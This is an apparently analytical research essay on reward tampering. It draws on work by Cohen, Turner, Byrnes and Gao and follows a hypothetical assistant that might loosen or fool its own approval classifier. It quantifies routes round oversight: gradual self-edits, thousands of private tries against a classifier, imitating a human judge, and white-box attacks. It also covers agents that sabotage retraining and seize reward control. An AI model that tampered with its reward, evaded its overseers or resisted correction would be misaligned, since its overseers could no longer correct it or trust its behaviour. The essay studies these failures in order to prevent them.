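The assumption about the range of actions clearly fails for simple systems that can do only a few things, but Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* points out that internet access could make many complex actions available. The assumption about bias looks the most doubtful when the reward is approval. An AI trained on a great deal of human writing would have read many accounts of people rewarding work because they wanted it done, and hardly any of people rewarding a number in a register for its own sake, so it might start with a strong bias towards the intended reading of the reward. It is hard to say whether that bias would survive a thousand-step horizon.

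If all the assumptions hold, the result is much worse than a lazy assistant. Once an agent controls its reward, the main remaining threat is that somebody will take that control away, so it benefits from any resource that makes this less likely. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen and his colleagues conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy and leave too little for growing food. This agent behaves like the survival agent in the 2016 paper, but its behavior comes from uncertainty about the goal rather than from the choice of objective.

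### Reward as reinforcement

Alex Turner rejects the premise that a trained agent is trying to get reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argues that reward only strengthens the computations that led to it. This process doesn't guarantee that the agent will think about reward, let alone want it.

He imagines a trainer who presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot is presumably processing information about rubbish and bins at the time, so the training strengthens its tendencies to recognise rubbish, pick it up and carry it to the bin. Later the robot becomes clever enough to understand the button. It could press the button itself, but that would only strengthen its tendency to press buttons, and it would stop clearing up rubbish. If it has learned to want to clear up rubbish, it will leave the button alone. The realistic agent reasons the same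 way, except that it judges its options by its reward function, while the robot judges them by its learned desires.

Turner argues that training need not produce agents that want reward, even though it selects for agents that get a lot of it, because it selects just as strongly for anything that reliably accompanies reward. If the rewarded goal is always the only red object in the room, training favours agents that head for red objects as much as it favours agents that seek reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but few people make that their main aim.

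Some mathematical results guarantee that RL will find the policy with the highest reward, but they typically require the agent to try everything. Turner points out that by this logic, a learning algorithm could force anyone to become a drug addict if drugs were rewarding enough. Real agents don't try everything, and one that did would soon destroy itself.

Turner allows that an agent could come to want reward. If it is already thinking about reward when it makes a successful decision, training may strengthen that thought too, and he expects intelligent agents to develop some weaker desires for reward. An agent that presses the button by accident early in training might also learn to press it again, so he would keep the button out of reach until the agent can foresee what pressing it would do. His collaborator Quintin Pope remarked that an AI might seize the button to stop anyone from using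 it to change what the AI wants. An agent might tamper with an internal classifier for the same reason, even if it had no interest in the classifier's score.

In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to one family of RL methods, in which the agent learns which actions to take without building an explicit model for planning. Language models raise a further difficulty because their pretraining text discusses reward and AIs that seek it, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Partly for this reason, Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary RL won't by itself produce a system that puts reward ahead of its tasks.

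The dispute with Cohen and colleagues is over what training produces, which neither side can settle from the definition of reinforcement learning. The argument about ambiguity is strong if training produces an agent that treats past rewards as evidence about what it should maximise. But if the agent is a collection of habits and desires that happened to lead to reward, it has no particular reason to run the test.

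### Aiming at the verdict

Turner makes a separate argument about agents that designers deliberately train to seek a grader's approval. Suppose we want an AI to make diamonds. We build a grader that estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce, and we train the AI to propose plans with the highest possible grades. If the training works perfectly, the AI will search for high grades, and it will have no reason to prefer plans that would produce a lot of diamonds over plans that exploit a mistake in the grader. A thorough search may even favour the plans that exploit mistakes, since a large enough mistake can give a plan a higher grade than any real plan for making diamonds.

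An AI that wants diamonds would treat the same discovery differently. If it noticed that a plan looked good only because of an error in its own estimates, it would correct the error, because the plan wouldn't lead to more diamonds. The same distinction applies to Dana's assistant, which could want Dana to be pleased or just want the classifier to report that she is.

This exposes a limit of current reward function optimization. An assistant that scores all its plans with today's classifier won't edit the classifier, but it still optimizes for the classifier's approval, so it will keep finding plans that the classifier overrates, like the cancelled lunch with Dana's sister. Everitt and colleagues say their solution deals with tampering and leaves open the problem of specifying a good reward function. Turner's argument suggests that this problem matters more as the planner becomes more capable.

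Critics have replied that wanting diamonds runs into much the same trouble, because the AI would want diamonds as it understands them, and its understanding may differ from ours. It could fill a warehouse with something we wouldn't call diamonds and think it had found a clever new way to make diamonds. That seems right, and no one knows how to give an AI exactly the desire they have in mind. But an agent that wants the classifier's approval gains from every classifier error it can find, while an agent that is mistaken about diamonds isn't looking for mistakes and may welcome a correction if it still cares about the thing we were trying to describe.

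### Desires and the reward function

Byrnes agrees with much of this but is less reassured by it. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, which predates Turner's essay, he pictures an RL system as an agent with desires and a demon, representing the learning algorithm, that edits them. If the agent rates an event at 10 points and the reward function gives it −5, the demon lowers the agent's desire for whatever the agent was thinking about at the time. This method is crude, so it often lowers the desire for the wrong thing.

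The agent plans by consulting its desires. It can't use the reward function to calculate how much reward an imagined plan would get, and it learns about the function only from the rewards it actually receives. This design differs from current reward function optimization, in which the reward function itself scores the simulated futures.

A planning agent therefore protects its desires but has no general reason to protect its reward function. If Dana's assistant wants her to be happy and realises that the demon may one day remove that desire, its default reaction is to sabotage the demon. It might target the classifier precisely because it cares about Dana. An assistant that desires reward itself would protect that desire too, and would willingly make the reward function return infinity. The common claim that intelligent agents preserve their goals thus gives little reason to expect an approval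 classifier to stay intact.

Byrnes acknowledges that sabotage isn't inevitable. People know that their brains can change what they want, and they often don't mind. Someone who prefers chocolate ice cream isn't troubled that they might prefer strawberry one day, but would be horrified to gradually stop loving their children. An AI could come to approve of having its desires edited, and Byrnes would like it to.

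Byrnes distinguishes a weak drive for reward, where an agent prefers more reward when other things are equal, from a strong one, where it cares about nothing else. He expects the weak drive to be more common, because many things besides the reward signal get credit for a reward. If most of that credit goes to thoughts that come slightly before an unexpected reward, the signal itself arrives too late to get much of it.

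Another consideration, which he calls "Finders Keepers", is that later desires tend not to displace the first desire to predict a reward. A child learns that candy is good long before learning that it sets off certain signals in the brain. By the time the child hears about the signals, the desire for candy already predicts the reward, so the demon has no mismatch left to correct. By this reasoning, an assistant that learned to want Dana's smile before it learned about its classifier would have some protection against wanting the classifier's output, though a language model that knew about reward classifiers from the beginning would have less.

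In that post, Byrnes thought that a robot with a reward button "might or might not" want to grab it. In 2025 he predicted that a robot will eventually grab a button that is pressed in plain view. This sounds more confident, but it fits the same theory, because a robot that sees the press can be thinking about the button just before each reward.

### Training too much or too little

Even an agent that starts with good desires may lose them as training continues. Training makes its desires match its reward function more and more closely, including the function's mistakes. Byrnes calls this over-sculpting in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*.

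Suppose Dana's assistant has come to want roughly what she wants. Its desires usually agree with the classifier, and nothing changes. Then, by chance, it cancels an appointment that Dana valued and gets 0.9 where its own desires would have predicted 0.2. Because the mismatch is large, the demon makes a large edit, and the assistant comes to like cancelling appointments. Training changes the assistant most where the classifier disagrees with its better desires. With enough experience, the assistant would want whatever the classifier rewards, which could include tampering if it ever tried that and was rewarded.

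One response is to stop updating the agent's desires before this happens while still letting it learn facts about the world. Byrnes thinks that switching off the updates after a fixed time won't work, because this assumes that the agent learns the intended desire before the distorted one, and he doubts that it would. He expects an AI to learn "don't get caught being misleading" before it learns "don't be misleading", because people get visibly annoyed as a direct result of catching it. The agent would then be going wrong from the first update, so there would be no good time to stop.

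More selective methods might do better. Designers could find a concept such as human flourishing inside the AI, make it strongly desirable by hand, and then prevent any other desire from growing as strong. The AI could also protect its own desires, as Byrnes does when he avoids cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted. If it understood the risk, it might refuse to try tampering even once, or hack into itself and turn down its own learning rate. Whether designers should welcome this depends on what the AI wants at the time, because an AI with bad desires has the same reason to protect them.

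Byrnes thinks human social instincts also rely on selective updating. In his hypothesis, a learned detector responds both to other people and to the thought of them, but it updates only when the senses confirm that somebody is there. This would help explain why most people don't learn to betray absent friends, even though they could often do so without suffering for it. An approval classifier could likewise update only on Dana's real reactions and never on imagined ones. The drawback is that errors can persist. A person who is terrified at the thought of spiders may meet thousands of harmless ones without becoming less afraid, because the fear itself keeps setting off the unpleasant reaction.

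Stopping updates also has more general drawbacks, which Byrnes calls the perils of under-sculpting. The smaller one is that the outcome depends on the order in which the agent learned things. People can read a reward function and try to work out what would maximise it, but predicting which half-formed desires an agent will have when the updates stop is much harder.

The larger drawback is that desires refer to concepts, and concepts change as an agent learns. Suppose the assistant has a fixed desire for Dana's approval, and then someone invents a safe drug that makes people agreeable. Dana could decide whether her approval counts when she is on the drug by thinking it over and consulting her own reactions, but the assistant has only a bundle of associations that now conflict. Byrnes thinks people underestimate this problem because they consult their own moral reactions when judging whether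 something counts as human flourishing, which makes the concept seem easy to extend to new cases. An AI without those reactions may extend it in ways that seem absurd to us.

A commenter on the post disagreed, arguing that language models such as Claude Opus already reason in detail about fairly unfamiliar moral cases. They also thought that much of morality comes from culture rather than innate instincts, citing the centuries when people lived alongside slaves and saw nothing wrong with slavery. If so, an AI could learn much of morality from text. Byrnes had anticipated part of this objection in a footnote, writing that strange science-fiction scenarios aren't really unfamiliar to a model trained on an internet full of science fiction. Truly new situations would be a harder test, but they are difficult to write down in advance.

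Researchers also disagree about how bad these failures would be. Some expect human extinction, while others expect an AI that drifts slowly off course or a future that is good but not as good as it could have been. Byrnes leans towards the more drastic outcomes, though he admits that this is "a vibe" without much argument behind it. He describes the choice between too much sculpting and too little as "pick your poison" and offers no plan for making it.

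## Would the approval signal itself disapprove of being changed?

An approval classifier that scores thoughts would also score the thought of tampering with it. Suppose Dana's assistant considers rewriting its classifier so that everything gets a 1. If the classifier predicts that Dana would be appalled, the plan gets a low score before the assistant acts on it, and the assistant may drop it. A low enough score can stop the plan without the assistant having to work out where the edit would lead or decide which standard to judge the result by.

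### A veto on the thought

Byrnes's theory gives some reason to expect approval to strongly influence self-modification. In *Social drives 2* he notes that a pain in the knee is just a sensation, whereas picturing oneself as a person with an injured knee involves a model of oneself. He thinks this self-model is closely tied to how one appears to others, so thoughts that involve it tend to feel good or bad depending on what friends and idols admire. A plan to modify one's own mind necessarily involves the self-model.

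Byrnes imagines someone who likes reading in bed and also likes walking alone outdoors. If their friends all admire the outdoors, this person will probably think of walking as what they really want and reading as a bad habit. If their friends are bookish, it would be the other way round. Byrnes expects this distinction to predict how people would change themselves if they could, for example with drugs or therapy. If this person could take a pill to remove either desire, they would presumably remove the one their friends looked down on.

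In the assistant, the protection would work like this:

1. The assistant thinks of rewriting the classifier.
2. The classifier reads the plan and recognises it as a form of cheating.
3. It predicts how Dana and the other people who count would react if they could see the plan, and it outputs a low score.
4. The low score makes the plan less attractive, and training makes similar plans less likely to come up again.
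5. The assistant does something else, and the classifier stays as it was.

Byrnes's agents normally learn about their reward function only from the rewards they receive, but here just thinking of the plan triggers a real penalty. The penalty comes before the edit, while the original classifier is still in place. Even if the assistant is sure that nobody will find out, it still gets the penalty, because the classifier evaluates the plan whether or not Dana ever sees it.

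### Recognising the plan and outweighing the gain

The veto works only if the classifier recognises the plan as tampering and the disapproval outweighs what the assistant expects to gain.

The classifier would have difficulty recognizing a plan to tamper with it, because it learned from Dana's ratings of emails, bookings and bills, and she has never rated an edit to a classifier. The assistant might think of its plan as "reducing false alarms in plan scoring", which is how an engineer would describe real maintenance of the sort Dana appreciates.

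Alignment researchers call the general difficulty the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem. If a rule blocks an agent's preferred route to a goal, the agent may take the closest route that the rule doesn't cover. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that an AI's scruples needn't resemble human ones, as long as they produce safe behaviour whenever the AI actually has a chance to go rogue. But its author concedes that this doesn't answer the worry that an AI with some long-term aims could find a route its scruples allow.

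The ten-step example gives a rough idea of how strong the disapproval has to be. An assistant that adds up its future scores by whichever classifier is in use gains 0.3n − 1 points from tampering, where n is the number of steps it plans ahead. Let D be the penalty for a plan that the classifier fully recognises as tampering, and r the degree of recognition, from 0 to 1. The assistant drops the plan if

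r × D > 0.3n − 1.

With a penalty of 10 points and full recognition, the veto holds for plans of up to 36 steps. If the classifier only partly recognizes the plan (r = 0.3), the veto fails beyond 13 steps. Over a long enough horizon, the gain from tampering will always exceed a fixed penalty, so the disapproval would have to grow with the gain or rule out the plan regardless of it. The veto is most reliable in agents that have little reason to tamper. For example, an assistant that doesn't care about its future scores has nothing to gain from raising them, so even mild disapproval would stop it.

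The penalty may also be small, since imagined approval is weaker than real approval, and the same is presumably true of disapproval. A weak signal can still shape people's habits because they trigger it often, but an assistant needs to rewrite its classifier only once.

Designers could try to reduce the gain instead. A commenter on Byrnes's 2026 post *Notes on technical alignment via human like social drives* argued for making AIs averse to risk, citing a report by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley. Such an AI would prefer a modest, guaranteed payment to a gamble on taking over the world, so people could buy its cooperation cheaply. Byrnes replied that the same caution would tempt the AI to give advice that pleases people and earns the payment, even if the advice doesn't work. He also thought that an AI acting freely in the world could take what it wanted without risk, so the payment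 would give it little reason to cooperate. The commenter granted that Byrnes had found a real flaw but still thought the plan could work. Byrnes's point about freedom seems to apply strongly to tampering. A takeover might fail, but an AI's edit to its own reward register could be almost certain to succeed, so risk aversion would give it little reason to hold back.

### When approval favours change

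Byrnes has a more basic reason to doubt that approval would keep an AI's motives in place. People often approve of changes in their own motives. Agents that plan usually protect their desires, because they will probably stop pursuing a goal if they stop caring about it. But Byrnes thinks people's preferences about their own desires come mainly from what their friends and idols would think of those desires. If their friends would be impressed by someone whose values mature over the years, they want their own values to mature too. They distinguish growth from brainwashing, but where they draw the line can also change.

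So approval protects the current classifier only where the people whose approval the AI values would mind losing it. Dana might be delighted if her assistant wanted to become less fussy. Byrnes even expects approval to make an AGI change itself more. Someone who craves candy and wishes they didn't can work against the craving, and an AGI would have better tools for this than people have. Without something like Approval Reward, he expects reflection to change an AGI's desires very little and mostly help it pursue them more effectively. The drive that is supposed to prevent tampering therefore also gives an AGI a motive to modify itself that other agents may lack.

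Approval also affects whom one admires, which then affects what one feels approval for. *Notes* gives the example of Bob, who might become a proud wine connoisseur because his friends think wine is great. But he might also start out loving wine, and come to admire other people because he gets excited when they talk about it. He would then feel proud to be someone they would admire.

Byrnes says that this kind of loop can mildly lock in a person's desires, but it could also lock in a mistake. If Dana's assistant enjoys clearing its task list, it may come to admire people who cut corners, and imagining their approval would reward it for cutting more corners. A classifier that sends many plans back for review would then seem like an obvious thing to cut.

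People sometimes do this with the actual people around them. In *Social drives 2*, Byrnes says that someone whose friends disapprove of their interests may lose touch with them and make new friends who think the interests are cool. Powerful people surround themselves with flunkies because it feels nice, and some of those flunkies started out as frank advisers. Byrnes considers himself quite frank, but he has noticed an unusually strong urge to please the few famous people he admires and has talked to. A powerful and admired AI might have the same effect on the people whose honest reactions it depends on.

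Programmers could break part of the loop by choosing whom the AI admires. Byrnes suggests they could do this with software that recognises particular people on video. But a self-modifying AI might be able to edit that software as well.

### Pride and the wish to impress

A person who feels proud of what they are doing gets the reward immediately and has no special reason to plan for it. But Byrnes says that Approval Reward also makes people want to impress a real person in the future, which is an ordinary goal. An AI with that goal has reasons to keep itself running, gather resources and preserve its desire to impress people. In the extreme case in *Notes*, a superintelligence that wants admiration brainwashes people into adoring it, then alters their brains so that they can adore it more intensely than any human can today. It wouldn't have to change its approval classifier, which would correctly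 detect their admiration.

Whether the veto survives in a very powerful AI therefore depends on which of these motives dominates. Byrnes debates this in a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist points out that when Byrnes is tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed, but a superintelligence could come up with lies so safe that it would never picture getting caught.

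The optimist answers that Byrnes worries about getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind it, but is hardly bothered by annoying someone in public when he is confident that he's right. That looks more like pride in being honest than fear of what others will think. People can also care how they would look to a cartoon character, and they don't plan to brainwash the character. One reader of the post suggested that the pessimist could reply that the confidence of being right may include some expectation that one's peers will eventually agree.

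Byrnes concludes that this kind of pride can survive extreme differences in power, but only if the designers set things up correctly. An assistant that takes pride in being honest would have a reason to reject a dishonest edit to its classifier regardless of how Dana would react. If the assistant mainly wants her praise, it has a reason to refuse only as long as the edit would make her praise it less.

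Byrnes suspects that learning from one person's approval tends to produce a desire for praise. Suppose an AGI learns from Hugh's approval. Some of the behaviour Hugh approved of was honest and some wasn't, but he expressed approval every time, so his approval is the easiest thing for the AGI to start wanting. Byrnes therefore prefers to start from a desire, as in the story where Bob already loves wine. Designers would give the AGI an innate dislike of being confused and hope that this grows into pride in finding out the truth and telling it to people. If this worked, the AGI would have a further reason not to fool its own classifier with false beliefs.

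### Twenty small edits

A classifier that would reject blatant tampering might still let small changes through. Suppose that Dana likes an assistant that adapts, so its classifier accepts any edit that loosens its standard by at most 5 percent. If we call the original strictness 100, the first edit brings it down to 95. The edited classifier then judges the next edit, which takes off 5 percent of 95 and leaves 90.25. After twenty edits the strictness is

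100 × 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36.

The original classifier would have rejected a 64 percent loosening in one step, but no one ever asked it to judge that change.

This assumes the limit stays at 5 percent, but a less strict classifier might well accept larger edits to itself. Suppose the limit rises in inverse proportion to strictness, so that a classifier at half its original strictness accepts a loosening of 10 percent. Each edit then removes 5 points of the original 100, and no strictness remains after the twentieth edit.

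| Accepted edits | Strictness if the limit stays at 5 percent | Strictness if the limit rises as strictness falls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 95 | 95 |
| 5 | 77 | 75 |
| 10 | 60 | 50 |
| 20 | 36 | 0 |

The assistant needn't intend any of this. It might make each edit because the classifier had rejected a good plan that morning.

A classifier with a strict limit can also let harmful edits through because it fails to recognise them. Alek Westover and Anshul Khandelwal helped write a post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, about a similar scenario in which developers look for AI agents that have drifted away from what people want. The developers correct the agents they catch, but those agents eventually drift again, while the ones they miss stay as they are. Undetectable misalignment therefore becomes more common over time, and better detection only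 slows this.

If a checker misses 2 percent of harmful edits, the chance that at least one gets through in a hundred attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. Halving the miss rate only about doubles the number of attempts needed to reach the same chance. An internal classifier is worse off than the developers in the scenario, because an edit it misses may damage the classifier itself and make the next one easier to miss.

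### Judging the whole sequence

The assistant could avoid the gradual loosening by looking ahead. Before making the first edit, it would predict which further edits the loosened classifier would accept and judge the final result by its present standard. All twenty edits together would loosen the standard by 64 percent, so it would refuse the first. This is the realistic agent's reasoning applied to a chain of edits. Foreseeing just the second edit would be enough for it to refuse, because two edits together already loosen the standard by 9.75 percent.

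But this would also block a lot of legitimate correction. Suppose the original classifier was far too strict and rejected any plan Dana hadn't explicitly asked for. Over twenty weeks, her feedback would loosen it by 5 percent a week until it suited her. The numbers are the same, so an assistant that judged the whole sequence by its original standard would resist her first correction. To tell the two cases apart, it would have to consider how the changes came about as well as where they ended up.

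Byrnes discusses a larger version of this drift in *Notes*. He imagines an AGI that takes pleasure in people's happiness and also wants to follow social norms. Taken to its limit, the first desire would lead the AGI to fill the universe with matter arranged only to feel pleasure. The norms forbid this, but the pessimist worries that the AGI would gradually shift them until they allowed it, possibly without meaning to. Human culture has also drifted a long way with barely any forethought.

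The optimist replies that culture drifts because nobody is in charge of it. A single superintelligence could notice that its own behaviour was slowly changing people's judgment, and could object based on its current norms. This sounds inconsistent to the pessimist, since the norm-following desires were supposed to be safe because they don't aim at future outcomes. The optimist says that approval produces both norm-following desires and desires about the future, and that an AGI could care about the story of its whole life, including what kind of influence it has on the world. They never quite settle how much weight the later parts of that life would get when they conflict with the present. Byrnes concludes that the pessimist was wrong to call the problem unsolvable in principle, but that designers could still get the balance wrong.

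Byrnes calls a related choice the value drift dilemma. If designers don't lock in any of an AGI's values, such as the belief that torture is bad, they can't predict what it will want after radical changes in technology and understanding. Locking some in would prevent moral growth and make the AGI brittle when those changes came. Byrnes admits that he keeps going back and forth, rejecting each option in turn. He tentatively favors mostly leaving the values open, as human societies already do, and trusting the AGI to look ahead and preserve what matters to it. This approach depends heavily on the AGI's foresight and on its values being good enough to begin with.

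Another reader of the post proposed an AI that predicts where its self-modifications will lead. An AI that simply changes itself in response to real or imagined human feedback could easily drift from its starting values. One that looks ahead could notice that its changes lead to torture, and stop because it already thinks torture is bad. But it might also refuse changes that threaten some arbitrary concept it happened to start with. The commenter therefore wanted the AI to have a decent starting point and some motivation to defer to human feedback for its own sake.

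The proposal didn't include numbers, but a hypothetical example shows how it might work. Suppose an assistant gives 30 percent of the weight to how the end of the sequence of edits scores under its present standard and 70 percent to Dana's feedback, which is +0.5. If the edits would remove a rule about the length of reports, and that result scores −0.6, the total is 0.3 × (−0.6) + 0.7 × 0.5 = +0.17, and the assistant accepts the change. If the edits would end in cruelty, which scores −10, the total is −2.65, and the assistant refuses despite Dana's favourable feedback.

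This allows minor corrections while blocking disasters that the assistant can foresee. But it would also allow a moderate loosening if the assistant had influenced Dana to approve it, because the feedback would look the same. It protects better against catastrophic drift than against ordinary cheating, where a classifier comes to approve slightly too much.

### Whether the design would last

Byrnes raises self-modification twice in *Notes* but doesn't discuss it in detail. After describing how a dislike of confusion might grow into pride in honesty, he has the pessimist ask whether such a convoluted arrangement could survive unprecedented power, new technology and a new ability to self-modify. The optimist doesn't really answer, but says there may be a simpler way to understand the arrangement, which could lead to better designs.

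Byrnes used to think that people's pride in their own interests came partly from mistakenly assuming that others share their tastes. A smart AGI would soon correct that mistake, and the pride might disappear too. He now leans towards a different explanation, in which thoughts about oneself and thoughts about other people interfere with each other without any false belief. Pride with that origin would be more likely to last as the AGI became more intelligent, but he is still quite uncertain about this.

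The other mention is in a footnote, where Byrnes acknowledges that an AGI could eventually undo its designers' decisions by modifying itself or building successors. Still, he thinks his plans would be "reflectively stable, if they work at all", meaning that an AGI built this way would choose to keep its motives after thinking them over. He adds that he might be missing something and hasn't thought about it too carefully. He gives no reasons there for expecting this stability, and the claim is hard to reconcile with his view that approval makes people comfortable with changing what they want.

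## Is an internal classifier easier to fool than an outside judge?

If an approval classifier may fail to veto changes to itself, designers could move it out of the agent's reach or have people judge instead. That helps only if outside judges are harder to fool, and whether they are depends on what "internal" means.

### Three meanings of "internal"

The classifier that scores Dana's assistant could be internal in any of these ways:

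- It runs on the same machine as the assistant.
- It shares the assistant's neural network, for example as one extra output on the model that writes Dana's emails.
- The assistant can edit it.

Any of these can be true without the others. The classifier might run on Dana's laptop as a separate program that the assistant has no permission to open. A company might run the assistant and classifier as a single network in a data centre, where the assistant can't change its own weights. Or the assistant might have the password to a classifier on another continent. The commenter who questioned Byrnes wrote that people can't edit their minds, which is a claim only about editing. A person's sense of approval still runs in the same brain as the rest of their thinking.

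Four kinds of access or similarity could help an agent raise its score, and running the judge on a separate machine doesn't prevent all of them.

| What would help the agent | What makes it possible | Would a separate machine prevent it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading the classifier | A copy of its weights | Yes, if the agent can't get a copy |
| Testing plans in private | Scores on request, with nobody watching | Only if someone limits or records the requests |
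| Changing the classifier | Permission to edit it, or a security flaw | Yes, unless the agent can break in |
| Sharing the classifier's errors | The same network or similar training | No |

Permission to edit is the most powerful of these. An agent that can set its approval threshold to 0 doesn't need to look for the classifier's mistakes. But designers can withhold that permission no matter where the classifier runs, and the agent would still have the other three.

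### Reading the weights

A neural network computes its score through a long chain of arithmetic. Anyone who has the weights can work backwards through the chain and find out, for every number in the input at once, whether raising it slightly would raise or lower the score. Security researchers call this a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the scores and has to learn the same thing by trial and error. Suppose a plan reaches the classifier as 1,000 numbers. The simplest black-box method needs 1,001 scores, one for the original plan and one for each number after nudging it. A white-box attacker gets the same information with about as much computation as it takes to produce a few scores.

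Small, carefully chosen changes to an input can make neural networks misjudge it badly, and Leike and colleagues list this weakness as one way an agent might game a reward model. It is less clear how much the weights would help Dana's assistant. The words in an email can't be adjusted by tiny amounts, so the calculation only suggests which words to swap. A classifier that reads thoughts takes numbers from inside the network as its input, which suits the attack better. But the assistant would then need fine control over its own internal states, and a copy of its weights alone wouldn't provide that.

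### Five thousand private tries

Suppose that each time the assistant writes a bad plan, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of fooling the judge, whether the judge is the classifier or Dana. The assistant can test plans on the classifier for free, without anyone noticing. The chance that at least one of 5,000 tries succeeds is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99 percent.

If the assistant tries its plans on Dana instead, each one also has a 5 percent chance of making her realise what it is doing, and then she switches it off. She catches it after about 20 tries on average. The chance that the assistant succeeds first is

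0.001 / (0.001 + 0.05) ≈ 2 percent.

The two judges are equally accurate, so the whole difference comes from the assistant's ability to retry against the classifier without penalty. If the classifier were ten times as accurate, the assistant's chance of fooling it in 5,000 tries would fall to 39 percent, but 50,000 tries would bring it back to 99 percent. If Dana were ten times as accurate, the assistant would fool her only about 0.2 percent of the time.

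These numbers don't depend on the classifier running on the assistant's machine. A web service that scores any text for free and keeps no records would be just as exposed. Designers could also record every request to an internal classifier. If each private try carried even a 0.1 percent risk of discovery, the assistant would have an even chance of being caught before it succeeded. And if the classifier scores plans as the assistant thinks of them, the search itself might reduce the assistant's reward.

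An outside judge loses much of her advantage if the agent can predict her. The assistant has seen years of Dana's ratings, so it could train its own imitation of her and search for plans that fool the imitation. Suppose each of those plans has a 10 percent chance of fooling the real Dana, and she still has a 5 percent chance of catching the assistant each time. The assistant would fool her before she caught it about two-thirds of the time, up from 2 percent.

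The calculation also treats the tries as independent, which could be wrong in either direction. If the classifier has no weakness of the kind the assistant is looking for, 5,000 similar plans would all fail. But if the assistant can use the scores to guide its search, for example by building on a plan that raised the score from 0.5 to 0.6, it might need far fewer than 5,000 tries.

### Overoptimizing a fixed classifier

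Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what this kind of search does when the classifier stays fixed, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They optimized language models against an imitation of a judge, then checked the results with the judge itself. Paying people for so many judgments would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the "gold" model, served as the judge. They trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to imitate it by predicting which of two answers it would prefer.

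The experiments used two methods to find answers that the proxy scored highly. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers to a question, and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores are used to train the language model. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score kept rising, a pattern called reward-model overoptimization.

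Gao and colleagues fitted simple formulas to the gold score. Let d be the distance between the original model's answers and the optimized ones (technically, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ). The gain in the gold score is

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, α measures how much real improvement comes from following the proxy at first, and β measures how fast the proxy's errors offset that improvement.

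With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n gain peaks at 1.25 when the distance d is 2.5, and falls back to zero at d = 5. Reaching the peak would require selecting the answer the proxy scores highest out of about 1,400. Losing the whole gain would require around 200 billion answers, because d grows very slowly with n. Reinforcement learning can reach much larger distances, since each training step starts from where the last one ended.

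Random errors in the proxy can't easily explain the fall in quality. If the proxy's score is the true quality plus random noise, the highest-scoring answers are partly those whose scores the noise happened to raise. When the noise varies as much as the quality does, quality rises only half as much as the proxy's score, but it still rises. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy trained only on cases where longer answers were better may keep rewarding length even when answers become far too long.

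The optimized models didn't read or change the proxy's weights. The proxy was a separate network, and both search methods used only its scores. Leike and colleagues describe a similar failure from earlier experiments with Atari games. Researchers trained a reward model on human feedback, froze it and used it to train a new agent from scratch. During training, the agent's score from the reward model rose while its actual game score plummeted. A fixed classifier can therefore be a poor judge even if it is perfectly secure.

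Gao and colleagues warn against extrapolating their curves to an AI that actively manipulates its proxy, because their models weren't capable of that. They also found that a policy with 6 billion parameters exploited the proxy about as much as one with 1.2 billion. This is slightly reassuring about more capable agents, but the comparison covers only two sizes, both small by current standards.

Later work found overoptimization even when the reward was inside the agent's own network rather than in a separate reward model. Some training methods adjust a language model directly to match people's preferences, so the model's own probabilities in effect serve as the reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested such methods, using GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for the true reward, and found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement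 learning still fitted well.

More feedback helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much improvement a given amount of feedback can support. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed divergence (Gao's d squared), the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K).

They tested the part about feedback with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. When the gold model's labels had no noise, the formula accounted for 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the best achievable gain.

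If the formula holds, doubling the useful K requires doubling log M, and so squaring the number of comparisons. If Dana compares 20 pairs of plans a week, she makes about 1,000 comparisons in a year. To support twice as much optimization, she would need about a million, which would take more than 900 years. Even then, the gain would grow by only about 41 percent (a factor of √2). The theory assumes that nobody chooses comparisons in response to earlier results, so Dana might do better by concentrating on plans that the assistant has started to exploit. In practice, her classifier would also have learned from many other people before it learned from her.

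### Shared blind spots

A classifier that shares the assistant's network may make the same mistakes the assistant does. Suppose the assistant writes 1,000 plans and 100 of them contain a serious error. A judge that misses 20 percent of the errors lets 20 bad plans through. If whatever misled the assistant also misleads the judge, and the judge therefore misses 80 percent, 80 bad plans get through.

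The best evidence for shared errors comes from language models that judge answers, including their own. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) studied whether such models favour their own answers in medicine. A model that prefers its own answers may just be writing better ones, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) also points out, so the medical study compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the ranks a panel of other models gave the same answer. Every model ranked its own answer more favourably than the panel did.

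Hiding who wrote the answers wouldn't have helped much, because the bias shrank slightly, by about 8 percent, when the researchers revealed the names. The judges also favoured answers from other models in their family about as much as their own. This suggests that they preferred a certain kind of answer, whether or not they recognised it as theirs. Recognition may still matter in other settings. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) reports earlier research in which models that were better at recognising their own text also favoured it more.

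A separate judge may therefore not be independent. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour models that behave similarly to them, even when they aren't from the same model family. If Dana's assistant sent its plans to another company's AI for approval, the two might still have learned the same bad habits from similar text. Running the judge on the other company's server would stop the assistant from editing it, but wouldn't correct those habits.

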